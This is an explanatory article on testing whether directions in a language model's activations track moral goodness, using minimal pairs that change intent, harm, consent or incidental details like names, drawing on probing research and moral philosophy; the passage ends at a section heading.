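# Minimal-pair tests of moral directions in language models: morally relevant and morally irrelevant changes to a scenario

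## What a minimal-pair test of a moral direction is

A minimal-pair test of a moral direction checks whether a number computed from a language model's internal state tracks how morally good or bad the situation described in its input is. The tester writes a short scenario, changes one thing in it, and compares the number before and after. If the number tracks moral goodness, it should change when the edit is morally relevant and stay the same when it is not. The test is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and its design comes from linguistics and software testing. Its main advantage is that nobody has to decide whether any of the scenarios is right or wrong.

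### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into words and fragments of words. At each of its layers, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the text. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied a small model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation, so each activation is a point in a space with 2,048 axes.

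A direction is a fixed line in that space, and it takes 2,048 numbers to specify one. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, so that the more of a concept a text contains, the further along the line its activation lies. To find out how far along it lies, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. This operation is projection, and the sum is the score. For an activation *a* and a direction *d*:

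score = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

With three numbers instead of 2,048, the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a score of 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. Researchers usually scale the direction to length one, as here, so that its length doesn't affect the score.

Directions often come from probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict a property of a text from a model's internal representation of it (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The researcher collects labelled texts, runs each one through the model, records the activations and trains the probe on them without changing the model. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation. It computes the weighted sum, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the label applies. The trained weights form a direction. Reblitz-Richardson obtained directions this way at every layer,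 first averaging the activations over all positions so that each text gave a single point.

Early probes tested for properties unrelated to ethics. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a run of studies, which peaked between 2016 and 2019, that tested whether properties such as word class or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. They often could, but researchers have disagreed ever since about what this shows, and they disagree more sharply when the property is goodness.

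### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on scenarios that people have marked as good or bad, and the probe then sorts 95% of new scenarios correctly. The direction it learned may represent goodness, but the probe could also have reached that accuracy in other ways.

The probe itself may account for part of the success. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training texts. With so many more numbers than texts, a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of the training texts, even a random one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also running each probe on a control task, which is designed so that only the probe itself can learn it. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the control task gives better evidence about the model.

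Testing on new texts guards against plain memorisation, but not against properties that accompany the label in both the training and test texts. If the bad scenarios in a collection mention weapons more often than the good ones, a direction for weapons will score well on both sets. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) gives this warning about its own probes, whose training and test examples all came from one language model and one prompt.

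In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on ETHICS, a widely used collection of scenarios with moral labels. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy ranged from 84% on utilitarian scenarios to 95% on scenarios about virtue. They then reworded test scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly, and they concluded that the probes rely in part on the phrasing of the benchmark's templates.

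Probes for truth have had a similar problem, which is easier to diagnose because the right answers are known. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets that separate truth from a property that often accompanies it. In an example from one set, the model is given the sum 7 + 6 and told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones, so a probe that tracks obedience to instructions will score the wrong answer higher. All eight of the earlier probes they examined failed at least one of three such tests.

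The labels may also capture a different property from the one the researcher has in mind. Reblitz-Richardson pairs a sentence that has moral content with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. A direction derived from such pairs can be used to detect that a text involves morality, which Reblitz-Richardson calls a low bar, but it does not necessarily distinguish a kind act from a cruel one.

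It is hard to say where a better set of moral answers to test against would come from. A verdict label, meaning a judgement that a particular scenario is right or wrong, records what some person thought. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) describes a classifier built on such labels as at best a snapshot of a few dozen annotators' minds at the moment of labelling. A direction that agrees with the annotators might represent goodness or what annotators of that kind tend to approve of, and more labels from the same people cannot show which. Von Klinski and colleagues could rely on arithmetic, but a tester of moral directions has nothing comparable and so has reason to want a check that doesn't use verdicts.

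### One nurse, four edits

The check works with minimal pairs: two scenarios that differ in one stated respect and are otherwise as alike as possible. Take this scenario as the original:

*Anna, a nurse, gave a patient a double dose of a painkiller. Anna knew that the dose was double. The patient had not agreed to it. The patient suffered no harm.*

Four edits, each starting afresh from the original, give four minimal pairs.

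| Feature | Original | After the edit | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Anna knew that the dose was double | Anna did not know that the dose was double | Relevant |
| Harm | The patient suffered no harm | The patient suffered serious harm | Relevant |
| Consent | The patient had not agreed to it | The patient had agreed to it | Relevant |
| Name | Anna | Maria | Irrelevant |

A change is relevant if the tester believes the edited feature can alter the moral standing of the act, and irrelevant if the tester believes it cannot. The last column of the table therefore contains opinions, and whether they bring moral labels back into the test is a separate question. These opinions are weaker than verdicts, because two people can agree that it matters whether Anna knew even if one thinks she did something seriously wrong and the other thinks it was a minor lapse.

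The tester runs all five scenarios through the model, projects their activations onto the direction, and calculates the score shift for each pair, which is the edited scenario's score minus the original's. The score should shift for the edits to knowledge, harm and consent, but it should show invariance for the change from Anna to Maria, meaning that the shift stays within a margin the tester has stated beforehand. The margin is necessary because almost any change of wording alters the activations a little.

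A stricter version of the test also requires the score to move in a predicted direction, for example to fall when the patient comes to harm. This version needs a sign label, which is a judgement of which scenario in the pair is morally better, but it still doesn't need a verdict on either scenario by itself.

### The four possible outcomes

Suppose the edits to knowledge, harm and consent each move the score by about 2, and the change of name moves it by 0.1. Both predictions hold, as we would expect if the direction represents goodness. A direction that merely reflected the phrasing of its training texts would be unlikely to produce this result. But a direction for blame, or for how upset a reader would be, could produce much the same numbers, so the result does not show that the direction represents goodness in particular.

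If changing the name also moves the score by 2, the direction responds as strongly to a morally irrelevant change as to a relevant one. It may respond to any change in the text, or it may carry moral information mixed with information about names. The tester cannot tell which from these pairs, and the shift for harm loses most of its value as evidence.

A score that hardly changes for any of the four edits suggests that the direction represents something all the versions share, such as a medical topic. A direction from moral-versus-neutral pairs like Reblitz-Richardson's would quite possibly behave the same way, because a nurse's double dose is a moral matter in every version. Without the morally relevant edits, this result would look like a success, even though a direction unrelated to morality can also be unaffected by changes to names.

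In the remaining case, the score changes when the edit involves the name Maria but not when it alters knowledge, harm or consent. This is the clearest evidence against the direction, because whatever the direction represents has more to do with names than with the moral features the tester chose.

Actual results are seldom this clear, since a direction may respond to harm but not to consent, or respond only in some scenarios. Fitzgerald's experiment shows what a mixed result looks like, although it tested the outputs of a trained classifier and not a direction. The classifier correctly labeled 99.55% of 2,000 test items from Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives about moral and immoral actions. Fitzgerald then made small edits that reversed the correct label, such as turning the cigarettes that a child hands to classmates into candy cigarettes. Accuracy on 188 of these edited items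 fell to about 52%. A classifier whose output never changed would have been wrong on nearly all of them, so the output changed for about half of the edits that should have changed it, a weakness that the first test had not revealed. Morally irrelevant edits, which swapped names or genders, had no visible effect, and accuracy on those items was 100%.

### Where the method comes from

The first minimal pairs were pairs of words that differ in a single sound. Linguists used them to find out which differences in sound matter in a language. "Bat" and "pat" mean different things, so the difference between *b* and *p* matters in English. If a speaker draws out the vowel in "seat", listeners still hear the same word. Native speakers judged which differences change a word and which do not.

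Researchers later used the idea to test language models' grasp of grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, the best model tested, did so for 81.5% of the pairs, while individual people chose the grammatical sentence for 88.6%. The paper uses pairs because, when a researcher trains a classifier to judge grammar, it is hard to separate what the model already encoded from what the classifier learned in training. Comparing two sentences directly requires no classifier, as long as they are alike in length and vocabulary.

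Around the same time, other researchers were editing texts to expose shortcuts in classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and the reverse, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A classifier trained on the original reviews had 79.3% accuracy on originals but only 55.7% on the rewritten ones. It had learned associations such as one between a film's genre and the reviewer's opinion. Once the training data included both versions of each review, genre no longer predicted the label, and accuracy rose to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. Kaushik and colleagues also defined a spurious feature as, roughly, one that can be changed without affecting whether the label applies, and this definition carries over well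 to the moral case.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used such edits for testing instead of training. They wanted to address gaps in test datasets. In one well-known dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared where the first sentence implied the second, so a model could score well by noticing those words. Since nobody can fill every gap, they proposed that experts make several small edits to individual test items, usually ones that change the correct answer. The edited versions of an item form a contrast set, which shows which changes a model responds to. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models of the time did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. They noted that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning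 that they can reveal that a model goes wrong near a given example but cannot confirm that it is right there, because nobody can write out every possible edit.

Unlike contrast sets, the closest ancestor of the moral test does not need a correct answer for each edited text. This is CheckList, a method for testing language software introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). It drew on an older technique called metamorphic testing, which programmers use when they do not know what a program's output should be but do know how two outputs should relate. For instance, a tester may not know the sine of an angle but still know that a program must return the same value for that angle and for 180 degrees minus it.

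CheckList includes two kinds of test that follow this pattern. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues ran both on systems that rate how positive a text is, using unlabelled tweets about airlines. Swapping one person's name for another changed the prediction in 2.4% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the system. They also added insults such as "You are lame" to the tweets and counted a failure whenever the rating became more positive by more than 0.1. Google's commercial system failed in 34.6% of these cases.

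The two predictions about the nurse follow the same plan. Changing the name is an invariance test, and changing the harm is a directional test once the tester adds a sign label. CheckList treated each system as a black box and compared its outputs, while the moral test compares two scores on a direction inside the model.

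## Choosing changes that should matter: intent, consequences and consent

"Goodness" is too vague a target for a minimal-pair test. A researcher who says that a direction tracks goodness could mean that it tracks how wrong an act is, how bad the outcome is, how much blame the agent deserves, or what kind of person the agent is. These usually go together, but not always. If Anna gives a patient a double dose because a pharmacist mislabeled the vial, and the patient dies, the outcome is terrible even though Anna may deserve no blame. The tester therefore has to choose a target before choosing edits, because an edit that should change the score for one target may need to leave it unchanged for another.

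### Four possible targets

These distinctions are standard in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) separates judgements of character, of states of affairs and of actions, and treats responsibility, praise and blame as a further group. Ordinary speakers make some of the same distinctions. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, Malle (2021) points out that people call all kinds of events bad, including a broken leg or an unfunny joke, but reserve "morally wrong" almost entirely for intentional acts. Out of 100 randomly chosen uses of that phrase in a large collection of American English, only one referred to arguably unintentional behaviour.

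People also judge character separately from wrongness. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment about two chief executives, one who asked for a cash bonus and one who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness. Participants thought the one who wanted the table had the worse character, but they judged neither request to be wrong. Swapping the bonus for the table should therefore change the reading on a direction for character but not on a direction for wrongness.

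The table lists predictions for five edits to Anna's case. In the original, Anna knew that the dose was double. The patient had not agreed to it, and no harm followed. For the edit to Anna's aim, the original also needs a line saying that she wanted to relieve the patient's pain.

| Edit | Wrongness of the act | Badness of the outcome | Blame | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna does not know that the dose is double | Less wrong | No change | Less blame | Better |
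| Anna wants to hurt the patient | Disputed | No change | More blame | Worse |
| The patient suffers serious harm | Disputed | Worse | Disputed | No change |
| Anna knows that a heart condition makes the dose dangerous, but no harm follows | More wrong | No change | More blame | Worse |
| The patient has agreed, and Anna knows this | Less wrong | Little or no change | Less blame | Better |

A direction whose score changes only when the patient comes to harm probably tracks outcomes. If the score responds to Anna's knowledge and aim but not to the harm, the direction more likely tracks character. A change that is relevant to one of these targets can be irrelevant to the other. What Anna knew makes no difference to how badly things turned out for the patient, so a large shift in score when only her knowledge changes would be evidence against the direction tracking outcomes.

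When philosophers disagree about whether a feature matters, a direction that doesn't respond to it may not be wrong.

### Intent: what the agent knows and what the agent wants

Young and Saxe (2011) give a simple example of how much intent matters. People generally forgive a hunter who fires at a bird and accidentally hits a hunting partner, but if the hunter aims at the partner, they call it wrong and want the hunter punished. The example changes two things at once, because the hunter who aims at the partner both knows that the shot will probably hit a person and wants it to.

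The disagreement begins when the agent knows in both versions that harm will follow, and only the aim differs. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, makes the aim relevant to whether the act is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect, when causing the same harm as a means to the same end would be wrong. In the standard illustration, one bomber pilot attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, and another kills the same number of civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Under the doctrine, the first attack can be permissible, but the second is not.

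A good aim justifies causing harm only if the good effect is important enough. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain.

Critics think the doctrine confuses judging an act with judging the person who does it. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon discusses an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will stop the pain, but the drug will also cause death. Thomson thought it absurd that the permissibility of giving the drug should depend on whether the doctor intends the death or merely foresees it. A doctor who dislikes the patient and looks forward to the death has a serious moral fault, but the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

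Scanlon applies the same reasoning to the bombers. If a commander asked a prime minister whether a raid on a munitions factory was permissible, the answer would depend on whether the factory was a legitimate target and whether the expected deaths were in proportion to its importance, not on what the commander intended. On this view, killing civilians to demoralise a country is wrong because nothing justifies it. A commander who treats the demoralising effect as a justification reasons badly, but that is not what makes the raid wrong.

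If two scenarios have the same bombs, target and expected deaths and differ only in the pilot's intention, the doctrine of double effect implies that the wrongness of the raid can differ between them. On Scanlon's account it does not, although the pilot may be a worse person in one of them.

The dispute is still open. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson's objection misunderstands how intention enters into the doctrine, and restates the doctrine using a distinction between a type of act and a particular instance of it. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends Scanlon's wider theory as a workable alternative, but allows that his critique may overlook the doctrine's usefulness in particular dilemmas. Scanlon himself accepts that intentions sometimes affect permissibility. He thinks, for instance,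 that it would be wrong for a friend to keep listening to your campaign plans while secretly intending to run for the same office. But he thinks it is wrong because the friend lets you confide under a false assumption, so the intention matters only indirectly.

Ordinary judgements are closer to the doctrine of double effect. Cushman and Young (2011) report that people judge harm worse when it is a necessary means to a greater good than when it is a side effect. So a direction that a model learned from human writing may well respond to the agent's aim, regardless of which philosophers are right.

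Whether an agent's knowledge matters morally is much less controversial than whether their aim does. Even Scanlon, a critic of double effect, makes permissibility depend partly on what the agent could reasonably believe, because his version of the rule against killing prohibits acts that it is reasonable to believe will lead to someone's death. The main exception is the theory that an act's rightness depends entirely on its actual consequences. Its defenders would say that Anna's ignorance excuses her but doesn't make the act any less wrong.

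A tester should state explicitly what the agent knew or wanted, and avoid the word "intentionally". Joshua Knobe found that people are more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on double effect illustrates this with a runaway trolley. Many people would call a worker's death a side effect if someone diverted the trolley towards that worker and away from five others, but they are more inclined to call it intended if the trolley was diverted away from a rare wildflower. The word "intentionally" can therefore introduce a moral judgment into a pair that was meant to contain none.

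### How people weigh belief, desire and outcome

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) measured how much each of these features matters to people, using stories that work much like minimal pairs. Each of the eight stories had eight versions, which independently varied whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted it to, and whether harm occurred. In one story, Jenny is welding metal while her partner holds it. She either thinks or does not think that the heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner's hand, and she either wants or does not want this to happen. Her partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time.

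Visitors to a website each read one version of every story. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved. Two more groups of 160 rated whether the behaviour was permissible or forbidden and how much punishment the agent should receive. The table shows how much of the variation between versions of a story each fact accounted for. The rest came from combinations of the facts and from error.

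| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depended almost entirely on the agent's mental state. The outcome had far more influence on judgments of blame and punishment, although the agent's belief still mattered most.

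These percentages come from squared differences, so they exaggerate the contrasts. A score shift is a plain difference, so taking square roots gives a fairer comparison. Changing the agent's belief moved the average wrongness rating about four and a half times as far as changing the outcome did (√(62/3) ≈ 4.5). For blame, it moved the rating only about one and a half times as far (√(50/22) ≈ 1.5). A tester who edits both features could compare the two score shifts to see whether a direction behaves more like human judgements of wrongness or of blame.

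I would not expect a close match to those ratios, since they depend on the stories. A burnt hand is a fairly minor injury, and a death might have had a larger effect on the ratings. The ratings also come only from visitors to one website. They are a reasonable guide to what a model might learn from human writing, but they cannot settle what makes an act wrong.

A later experiment in the same paper changed the case in which the agent does not cause harm. Jenny's partner still lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned anyway. Judgements of wrongness hardly changed, but whether the agent had caused the harm now accounted for 56% of the variation in blame, and belief for only 25%.

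Cushman then tested this with two versions of a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed. In the other, the rival dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts. The runner does the same thing in both, but 34.5% of participants assigned no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when the rival was unharmed. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%. Removing a harm is therefore a different edit from giving it another cause, and a direction for blame may respond very differently to the two.

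People may also use the outcome as evidence about the agent's mind. Kupfer and colleagues describe research by Kneer and Machery, who found that observers infer more carelessness when the harm is more severe. This inference did not fully explain why severe harm led to harsher punishment. In Anna's case, a reader may conclude that she was careless if the patient dies, even though nothing in the text indicates it. Stating in both versions how carefully Anna checked the dose would make this less likely. It would also help with the edit to her knowledge, since "Anna did not know" leaves open whether she should have known.

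### Actual and expected consequences

Cushman's participants blamed people more when things turned out badly, but philosophers disagree about whether this is justified. Cushman gives the example of two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who behave equally badly and both lose control on an icy road. Only by luck does Hal hit a tree while Peter hits a girl playing in the snow. Under the Massachusetts law Cushman cites, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face two and a half to 15 years in prison.

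This is an example of moral luck. It conflicts with the Control Principle, the idea that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. The principle sounds right when someone steps on your toes because another person pushed them. Yet most people blame a murderer more than someone who attempted murder but missed because the intended victim happened to trip.

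Some philosophers keep the Control Principle and conclude that only intentions deserve praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral luck quotes Adam Smith in support of this view. Others say the successful murderer is responsible for a death as well, but is not blameworthy to a greater degree. Still others accept that luck can affect what people deserve. In the United States, murder generally carries a heavier punishment than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws, prescribes the same punishment for some completed and attempted crimes.

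In Anna's case, changing "The patient suffered no harm" to "The patient suffered serious harm" changes the outcome but not what Anna knew or did. Philosophers call this kind of difference resultant luck, and Thomas Nagel discussed it in his work on moral luck. The edit is clearly relevant to a direction for the badness of outcomes. Its relevance to blame is disputed. It matters to wrongness on some theories, but it has little effect on most people's judgements of wrongness.

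Changing the expected outcome avoids much of this difficulty. The expected harm of an act is the sum of the harms of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If a double dose has a 10% chance of causing a harm of size 50, and otherwise causes none, the expected harm is 5. If the patient has a heart condition that raises the chance to 40%, the expected harm is 20, even if the patient turns out to be fine. If Anna knows about the condition, giving the dose is more reckless, and most theories of right action would count that recklessness against the act.

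A theory that judges acts only by their actual consequences is still an exception, because it gives no weight to a risk that causes no harm. If Anna knows about the danger and the patient then suffers the harm, its verdict matches the others'. An edit that adds both facts has the widest support among these theories, but we cannot tell from it which fact the direction responds to.

### Consent

Consent can make an act permissible without changing anything about what physically happens. In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, Hurd observes that consent turns trespasses into dinner parties and batteries into football games. Dempsey argues that valid consent does this by creating an "exclusionary permission", which lets the other person disregard certain reasons against the act. If that person uses the permission, the act no longer wrongs the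 one who consented.

Consent is valid only if the person giving it is informed, acts voluntarily and is competent to decide. An informed patient understands roughly what the treatment involves and its risks. A voluntary decision is free from coercion and undue pressure. A competent patient can understand the choice and reason about it, which very young children and people in a delirium usually cannot.

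These conditions allow pairs in which the patient agrees in both versions. Anna might tell the patient that the dose is double, or say that it is the normal dose. She might ask for permission, or threaten to withhold all further pain relief unless the patient says yes. The patient might be clear-headed, or too feverish to follow the conversation. Such pairs are a harder test than changing "had not agreed" to "had agreed". A direction that responds only to the word "agreed" could pass the simpler test, but it would not distinguish an informed patient from a deceived one.

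An act can be wrong despite valid consent, because consent removes only the wrong to the person who gives it. If Anna takes the extra dose from another patient who needs it, the first patient's consent does not remove the wrong to the second.

There may also be limits to what people can make permissible through their own consent. *When consent doesn't work* (Hyams, 2011) argues for such limits on the basis of rights. Death is the most disputed case. Traditional Catholic versions of double effect prohibit a doctor from killing a dying patient as a means of ending the pain, even at the patient's request. In Thomson's example, by contrast, giving the drug is permissible partly because the patient wants it. A consent edit is therefore safer in a scenario about ordinary medical treatment than in one about euthanasia.

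Dempsey adds that consent may not change an act's moral status when the agent is insensitive to it. If Anna would have given the dose whatever the patient said, she was not acting on the patient's permission. The scenario should therefore say that Anna asked and waited for an answer, not just that the patient had agreed.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, value consent mainly because people tend to know what is good for them and dislike having things done to them against their will. If a scenario says that the patient was unharmed and never found out, a strict utilitarian may see little moral difference between the versions with and without consent, although the difference would be large under nearly every other moral theory.

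### Consequences, emotion and closeness in 22 language models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how three kinds of edit affect language models' choices in moral dilemmas. They started from an existing collection of dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". A language model drafted the edits, and they reviewed them by hand. The final set had 302 original dilemmas and 585 edited versions.

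In one dilemma, a criminal gang has taken a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The edit to consequences adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional edit adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help. The edit to closeness replaces the hostages with "your family".

They gave the dilemmas to 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model answered each version 60 times, with the question in three forms and the two actions in both orders. In most cases, an edit made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that breaks the rule. On average, the edits to consequences had the largest effect, followed by the emotional edits and then the edits to closeness.

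Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Edits to closeness had the largest effect, at 12.2 percentage points, followed by emotion at 10.5 and consequences at 8.3. This reverses the order in the models, but the survey was too small to establish the order in people. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (5 to 19 points for closeness, 4 to 18 for emotion and 4 to 13 for consequences). The participants were also mostly young Europeans and were told to answer from their first intuition.

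A more useful finding for minimal-pair tests is that a model can agree with people more often on the original dilemmas and still match their responses to the edits less closely. OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, fell into the same category as the human majority (for, against or divided) on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts for the emotional edits had a correlation of 0.61 with the human shifts. GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement on the originals, at 65%, but a lower correlation of 0.50 for the same edits.

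The size of the shifts is harder to interpret because, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge, they had no controls with morally irrelevant edits. We therefore can't tell how much of a 10-point shift would have come from adding any clause at all. The original dilemmas averaged about 36 words of context, compared with 46 for the consequence versions and 49 for the emotional ones. The closeness versions averaged only 38, so extra length probably explains little of their shifts.

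The study also measured choices rather than judgements of wrongness. A person might kill the gang's leader to save their family and still think it wrong. Malle cites several experiments in which asking people what they would do produced different patterns from asking what is morally acceptable.

Sauter and Schirmer used the pairs to construct a direction for each kind of edit in one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They subtracted the original's activation from the edited version's and averaged the differences, giving more weight to pairs in which the edit had made the model more willing to break the rule. Adding the direction to the model's activations on 32 new dilemmas increased the edits' effect on its choices, while subtracting it shrank the effect and eventually reversed it. Each kind of edit therefore changes the model's internal state in a way that carries over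 to new dilemmas and influences what the model chooses. This does not show that the directions are moral, since one constructed from descriptions of screaming hostages might represent vivid suffering or simply urgency.

Closeness is the easiest of the three edits to rule out, because not all sides would call it relevant. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, but a strict utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally. Popular opinion does not settle the matter either. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people generally approve of leniency towards friends and relatives but object to it when a role demands impartiality, as when a professor has to choose between students.

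The emotional edit does not appear to change the facts. Readers would already expect the hostages to be terrified, so the screams make their fear more vivid without adding much to it. If so, the edit is irrelevant to whether killing the leader is wrong, even though it affects what people choose. It would become relevant if it described additional suffering that the killing would prevent.

The remaining question is whether the edit changes the consequences, and that depends on how one reads it. Sauter and Schirmer meant to make existing benefits explicit without changing the outcome. If they succeeded, they changed only the emphasis, which is not a reason to kill someone under any major moral theory. But the hostage example also mentions "further crimes by the gang", which the original does not. Preventing more crimes is a real additional benefit and would carry some weight under nearly every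 theory. A tester who wants a relevant change in consequences should therefore change the consequences themselves, for example by increasing the number of hostages from one to five.

### A rule for choosing

The tester should fix the target, then ask for each proposed edit which moral theories allow the changed feature to affect that target. If nearly all of them do, the edit belongs in the main test, and a lack of response from the direction counts as a failure. Edits that matter only on some theories belong in a separate set. Results from that set help describe the direction, for instance as closer to blame than to wrongness, but should not count as passes or failures.

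The best candidate for a change that should affect how wrong an act is would make the act more dangerous, inform the agent of the danger, and have the harm occur. Changes to the agent's knowledge and to valid consent also belong in the main test, although knowledge doesn't affect wrongness under a theory based purely on actual consequences, and consent doesn't matter in itself under strict utilitarianism. The separate set would contain changes to the agent's aim with the expected harm held fixed, changes to the actual harm with the agent's knowledge held fixed, and changes to the closeness of the people involved.

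The lists change with the target. For blame, malice moves into the main test, because even critics of double effect accept that wanting to hurt someone reflects badly on the agent. Actual harm stays in the separate set because of the problem of moral luck. For character, both malice and knowledge belong in the main test, and harm the agent could not have foreseen becomes an irrelevant change. For the badness of outcomes, the main test changes what happens to the people affected, and the agent's knowledge and aim should make no difference.

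The rule prevents a tester from failing a direction because it matches one side of a dispute that philosophers have not settled. It still requires judgement about which theories to count and whether a feature that matters in general also matters in a particular scenario.

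## Choosing changes that should not matter: names, wording and incidental detail

Irrelevant edits test whether a direction that responds to harm responds just as strongly to everything else. A tester might change the nurse's first name or the weather in a scenario about a double dose, since no major moral theory makes the wrongness of the dose depend on either. Such edits can be harder to choose than they look, because an edit that is morally irrelevant in theory can still change what a reader infers. For example, if the original says that Anna "did not know" that the dose was double, changing this to "failed to notice" suggests that she should have noticed.

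An irrelevant edit therefore has to meet two conditions. The edited feature must not matter morally in itself, and changing it must not change what a reasonable reader would infer about something that does matter, such as intent, harm or consent. The table lists six kinds of edit, from most to least clearly irrelevant.

| Edit | Example | How it could become relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Anna becomes Maria | The name suggests a different gender, ethnicity or family tie |
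| Paraphrase | "Knew that the dose was double" becomes "was aware that the dose was double" | The new words hide who acted, or imply fault |
| Order of presentation | The sentence about consent moves ahead of the one about knowledge | The order suggests what happened first, or what caused what |
| Added neutral detail | It was raining that morning | The detail affects someone's duties, skills or motives |
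| Unrelated emotional text | The scenario follows a story about an unpleasant stranger | The reader takes the story as part of the same events |
| Point of view | "Anna gave" becomes "I gave" | The narrator shows remorse, or has a reason to lie |

The table ranks edits by how safe it is to claim that they should not matter, not by how strongly models react to them. Models sometimes react more to an edit near the top than to one further down. The evidence so far comes mostly from models' verdicts and advice, so it shows where to expect problems with a direction but does not measure those problems.

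### Names

For most readers, replacing Anna with Maria changes only the nurse's name. Replacing Anna with Ahmed also changes the nurse's gender and suggests a different ethnicity and religion. Under almost any moral theory, these differences don't make the dose more or less wrong, so a large score shift still counts against a direction for wrongness. If the score shifts for Ahmed but not for Maria, the direction has probably picked up a social bias from the model's training text, whereas if it shifts for both, the direction responds to names in general. A tester who averages the results of the two swaps can't tell which fault the direction has.

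A character's gender sometimes also changes what readers infer happened. For example, they may assume that a man shoves harder than a woman and therefore does more harm.

A shared surname can suggest kinship. If the nurse is Anna Nowak and the patient is Piotr Nowak, many readers will guess that they are related. A nurse who treats a relative may have a conflict of interest, a special duty, or a better idea of what the patient would want. An edit that creates or removes a shared surname therefore changes how close the two people seem, and moral theories disagree about whether closeness matters.

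The safest name swap keeps the same gender and apparent origin and avoids famous people. Using several replacement names also helps, because one name may have associations the tester hasn't thought of. Such swaps changed the output of some of the systems that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, but not that of Fitzgerald's moral classifier.

### Wording

A perfect paraphrase is morally irrelevant by definition, because it states the same facts, but few rewordings are perfect. Switching to the passive voice, for example, often leaves out who acted. If "Anna gave the patient a double dose" becomes "the patient was given a double dose", the reader no longer knows whether the mistake was Anna's. That matters for a direction that is supposed to track blame, but not for one that is supposed to track the badness of outcomes. Adding "by Anna" to the end of the passive sentence restores the missing fact,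 and the pair then tests whether the direction depends on grammar.

Verbs can cause the same trouble. "Gave" is neutral, but "slipped" suggests that Anna acted in secret, and "forced" removes the patient's consent altogether.

A tester can check a paraphrase without asking for moral judgements. One group of readers sees the original and another sees the paraphrase, and both answer factual questions, such as who gave the dose, whether she knew it was double and whether the patient agreed. If the two groups give different answers, the paraphrase has changed the story.

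### Order of presentation

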